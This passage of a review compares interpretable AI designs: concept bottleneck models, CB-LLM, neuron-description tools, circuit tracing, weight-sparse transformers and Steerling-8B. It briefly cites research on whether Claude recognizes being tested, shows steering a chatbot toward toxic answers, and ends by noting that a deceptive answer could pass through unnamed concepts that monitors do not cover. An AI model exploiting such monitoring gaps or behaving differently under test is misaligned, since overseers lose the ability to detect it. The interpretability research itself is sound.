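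The group's own model takes its concepts from the trained network's internal features, and a multimodal language model names them and labels a sample of images. It scored 73.70% on CUB and 72.18% on ImageNet at the same level of sparsity. It also leaks when decisions use ten or more concepts. The group says of CBMs in general that concept prediction "remains a black-box".

### Whether leakage matters

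Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a concept score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. To measure leakage, they left some image attributes out of the concept set. After training the model, they trained one classifier to predict a missing attribute from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from those labels and the model's internal scores. Leakage is the second classifier's advantage over the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the attribute.

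On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, a conventional CBM leaked 18.1%, compared with 45.5% for a standard network. On birds, both leaked 3.8%, so the concept layer had not reduced leakage. The group then added a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept alone. At its strongest, the penalty cut leakage to zero on Shapes3D, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On birds, it cut leakage to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Accuracy fell so far on Shapes3D because the concepts carry little information about the object's shape, which the model had to predict, so the conventional CBM could only have scored 100% by leaking. These CBMs used hand-labelled concepts, unlike the designs from Weng's lab.

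An accurate model may therefore need some leakage if its concept list is incomplete. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage can be benign, meaning that the model stays accurate and still improves when a user corrects its concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives his two conditions for models with a side channel, an extra set of numbers for information the concepts leave out. The side channel must contain all the missing information about the task, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own score.

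Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that these conditions are not enough. They construct cases that satisfy the conditions as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept makes the prediction worse by any chosen amount. For example, suppose a model adds its "red head" score to a number from the side channel, and the right total for a woodpecker is 1. If the head score is too low, at 0.6, the side channel may have learned to supply the missing 0.4. Correcting the head score to 1 then raises the total to 1.4.

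The proof shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. In experiments, the group reduced the harm substantially by penalizing, during training, any correction that increased the model's error. Neither the label-free CBM nor VLG-CBM has a side channel, so any extra information is in the concept scores. A user who overwrites a score to correct the concept also erases any other information the score contained.

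### What people gain from the concepts

Weng's lab has mostly asked people whether its explanations look reasonable. Oikarinen and colleagues had online workers compare the top five concepts from the label-free CBM with descriptions of the top five neurons in a standard network, for 350 photographs that both models had classified correctly. The workers found the CBM's explanation more reasonable in 64.2% of ratings, or 74.4% after the researchers excluded workers who had contradicted themselves. Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar comparison between VLG-CBM and the label-free CBM on 200 images. On a scale where 3 meant a tie and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM, the average rating was 3.33, a modest advantage. An explanation can look reasonable without being faithful, so these ratings do not measure leakage.

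Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts improve people's decisions. Across two studies, 705 participants sorted either emails into legitimate and fraudulent or birds into two species of sparrow. Some participants worked alone. Others saw only the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could change to see whether the label changed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

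On emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the label reached 81%, and both groups that saw concepts reached 83%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the label alone. The concepts helped more on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

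From both studies, the group concludes that CBMs can beat a label alone, but only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them. The sparrow task fits these conditions better than the email task, since most people don't know the species but can check for a striped chest. The sparrow model also had only six concepts, all with human labels. The label-free CBM for birds has 211, so its users would have far more to check.

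## Language models: built-in concepts or mechanistic interpretability

Weng's lab extended its concept layers to language models because the neurons of an ordinary language model are hard to label. On their ICLR slides, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), including Weng, write that neurons are "often polysemantic and difficult to explain". A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

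### Concept neurons for classifying text

The group's *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduces CB-LLM, which assigns a concept to each neuron of one layer before training. The text classification version resembles the label-free CBM. ChatGPT proposes the concepts, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a text-comparison model, rather than CLIP, provides the concept scores.

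A correction step sets each of these scores to zero if the score is negative or if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true class. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from them. Unlike the label-free CBM, CB-LLM ignores concept scores below zero. The group considers them ambiguous, since a negative score for "overpriced" could mean that a review praises the prices or that it doesn't mention them.

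The table compares CB-LLM with a standard model built on the same backbone, a small language model called RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Standard model | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.62% | 94.07% | 90.12% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.78% | 98.06% | 93.12% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.08% | 94.53% | 90.09% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.17% | 99.28% | 98.31% |

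CB-LLM comes within 0.6 percentage points of the standard model on all four datasets and beats it on two. With GPT-2 as the backbone, the gap on AG News is almost 2 points. Much of the accuracy depends on the correction step, which partly puts the answer into the concept labels. If a positive review says that the lobster was wonderful but overpriced, the correction sets its "overpriced" score to zero, so the neuron learns something closer to "negative review that mentions prices". De Santis and colleagues found a similar problem in VLG-CBM. Their test with nonsense concept names would show how much of CB-LLM's accuracy comes from having the answer in the labels.

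The group also asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for another concept bottleneck model, which the group built by combining two earlier methods and trained on only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset. Because both models are concept bottlenecks, the ratings don't show whether CB-LLM's explanations are better than a post-hoc method's would be. On film reviews the two models tied at 3.47. One of the top five texts for the neuron "clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint that a film relies on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye.

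An experiment on Yelp reviews gives better evidence because it tests how a neuron affects predictions. Removing the "overpriced" neuron changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews called something overpriced. The neuron may also respond to negative reviews in general, which would explain the other 21%.

### Steering a text generator

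A text generator chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. A short list of concepts doesn't contain enough information for that choice, so CB-LLM places a layer of uninterpreted neurons beside the concept neurons, and the final layer uses both. But the final layer may then rely on the uninterpreted neurons and ignore the concepts.

Sun and colleagues address this with adversarial training. A temporary classifier learns to predict the concept from the uninterpreted layer, while training adjusts that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. With four news topics, the ideal prediction is 25% for each. But the classifier is linear, so the layer could still carry the topic in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

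The group tested the method on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to zero, generated text without a prompt, and had another model check whether the text matched the concept. If the setting had no effect, the text would match by chance half the time with two concepts and one time in 14 with 14 concepts.

| Dataset (concepts) | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training | Perplexity, CB-LLM | Perplexity, standard model |
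|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 50% | 57% | 82% | 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp (2) | 50% | 69% | 95% | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AG News (4) | 25% | 52% | 85% | 18.25 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia (14) | 7% | 21% | 76% | 37.59 | 41.50 |

Adversarial training clearly makes the concept neurons matter. Perplexity measures how predictable the generated text is to a language model, here the ordinary Llama3-8B. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that small differences in perplexity are harmless because text that isn't fluent can score about 500. That is reasonable evidence that CB-LLM writes fluently, but its perplexity on Yelp is twice the standard model's, so the two scores are hard to call similar.

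The concepts in these tests were the datasets' own class labels, such as world, sports, business and technology news. A working "sports" neuron shows that people can control the topic, but not why the model named a particular player or chose a particular verb. Most of that information has to come from the uninterpreted layer. The group also built a chatbot with four concept neurons, two that detect harmless or harmful requests and two that produce harmless or toxic answers. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering its answers worked 91% of the time. The slides also demonstrate that anyone who can set the neurons can make the chatbot more harmful.

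In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model that used only these concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of a standard model. Adding an uninterpreted layer without restrictions closed most of the gap, but it cut the effect of changing a concept to about a third. These results are outside evidence for both the design's uninterpreted layer and the effort to restrict it.

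### Naming the neurons of a finished network

Weng also works on mechanistic interpretability, which is what her 2025 ISL Colloquium abstract calls her lab's automated tools for describing neurons. The best known is CLIP-Dissect, which she published with Tuomas Oikarinen in 2023. It runs a set of images through a network and records how strongly a neuron responds to each. CLIP scores the same images against a list of candidate words, and the tool returns the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses. If a neuron responds strongly to images of a cardinal and a woodpecker but not a crow, "red feathers" is a better match than "bird".

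The label-free CBM trains a unit to match a given word, the reverse of CLIP-Dissect, which finds a word for an existing neuron.

A description can match a neuron's strongest responses and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs and cats. An evaluator who looks only at the images that activate it will find that "animal" and "pet" both fit all of them. A better score divides the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron by the number that do either. In a collection of three pets and three other animals, "pet" scores 3/3 and "animal" scores 3/6.

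The group tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting the labels of a correct concept. They either deleted half the labels at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added false ones until the number doubled, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the ratio in the pet example. The score that uses only the strongest responses never fell when the group added false labels.

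These results weaken some of the lab's earlier evidence. The human ratings of concept neurons in CB-LLM and the label-free CBM both used only the neurons' strongest responses. CLIP-Dissect's matching score passed with some settings and failed with others. The group also says passing is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many images a description needs. Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree. With n randomly chosen images and |C| candidate concepts, the measured accuracy of every concept lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

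r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The chosen concept can then be at most 2r, or 4.6 percentage points, worse than the best candidate.

Rare concepts are harder to score. For AUC, the formula also divides by ρ(1 − ρ) inside the root, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, r rises to 0.73, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. Accuracy keeps its tight bound, but it failed both of the lab's label tests. A concept that appears in no image would still have 99.9% accuracy for a neuron that is active on one image in 1,000.

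Yan and colleagues also repeated the search on 100 resampled sets of images. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions varied more than those of an older tool that uses labelled image regions, and included odd abstractions such as "bibliographic". Even a stable, accurate description covers only what makes a neuron respond, so researchers have to intervene on the network to learn how it uses that response.

### Studying a language model as it is

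Much recent work on language models uses features instead of single neurons. It starts from the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild that activity. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for one concept.

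Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of causes. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of a layer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features. Researchers test whether a feature matters by changing its value and feeding the resulting difference into the original model, which is a stronger test than matching a neuron to a word.

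A transcoder never imitates its layer perfectly. If the layer outputs 10 for a prompt and the transcoder outputs 8, circuit tracing adds an error term of 2 so that the altered model behaves exactly like the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms change with the input. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error terms from one kind of feature circuit severely disrupts the model. Circuit tracing also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model drew information from one word instead of another.

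The best argument for mechanistic interpretability is that it works on models people already use. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits for various behaviours in production models. According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic that year about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

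*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well on common measures as those from trained models. Tests with random concepts showed a similar problem with using accuracy to judge image CBMs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal activity. In March 2025 the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. It later described a wider shift "from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on pragmatic interpretability".

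In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports that shift by citing Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested. In that research, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than complex methods. Probes and steering are useful for specific problems, but relying on them means giving up the aim of explaining the model's whole computation, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

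### Training language models to be readable

Developers can also make a language model easier to study by changing how they train it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for people to follow. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

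One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether the model closes a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did close nested lists incorrectly when given one. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence for an explanation than the fact that it looks reasonable. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

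*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and in complex tasks some neurons remained polysemantic. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They have also begun linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable neuron in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one.

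Guide Labs has gone much further in scale by building in concepts instead of sparse weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its concept layer has about 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned without labels. The score for each possible token is an exact sum:

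score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The group reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the score, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 5 to a token's score, unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 2, concepts account for 80% of the score, but people can read only the half that comes from named ones. Barbiero and colleagues excluded the unnamed concepts and found that predictions then depended almost entirely on about 500 named ones. When they kept only 16, the model's performance fell. For images, Weng's lab recommends far fewer than 500, at five concepts per class.

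Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. The exact trend is uncertain because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest models and distorts their results. The group writes of the network below the concept layer that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

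### Coverage, cost and frontier models

The approaches differ in how much of a model people can read and in what developers must do to get there.

| Approach | What people can read | Evidence of faithfulness | Cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM for generation | 2 to 14 concepts | Changing a concept usually changes the text as intended | About the same training time as ordinary fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters |
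| Steerling-8B | About 33,000 named concepts | Exact sum at the last step, but the names may be incomplete | Concept layer is 4% of parameters, plus labelling | 8 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nearly every step of a few simple tasks | Removing the circuit breaks the task, and one circuit predicted new errors | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
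| Circuit tracing | Features active on one prompt, apart from error terms and attention | Interventions on features | Training transcoders, then analysing each prompt | Production models |

Of the four, only circuit tracing explains a frontier model without changing it. A developer could add CB-LLM's concept layer to a finished model by fine-tuning, but the concepts in the resulting model would not explain the original. Steerling-8B's concepts have to be built in from the start. Madsen and colleagues project that the concept layer would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. The developer would also have to label the training text, and Guide Labs labelled more than a trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model.

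Built-in concepts are most useful when developers know in advance what they want to monitor or control, such as toxic answers. If nobody listed "deception" as a concept, a deceptive answer could pass through the unnamed part of the model. Circuit tracing doesn't need such a list, so it can reveal a mechanism that nobody expected, unless the mechanism is in the error terms.
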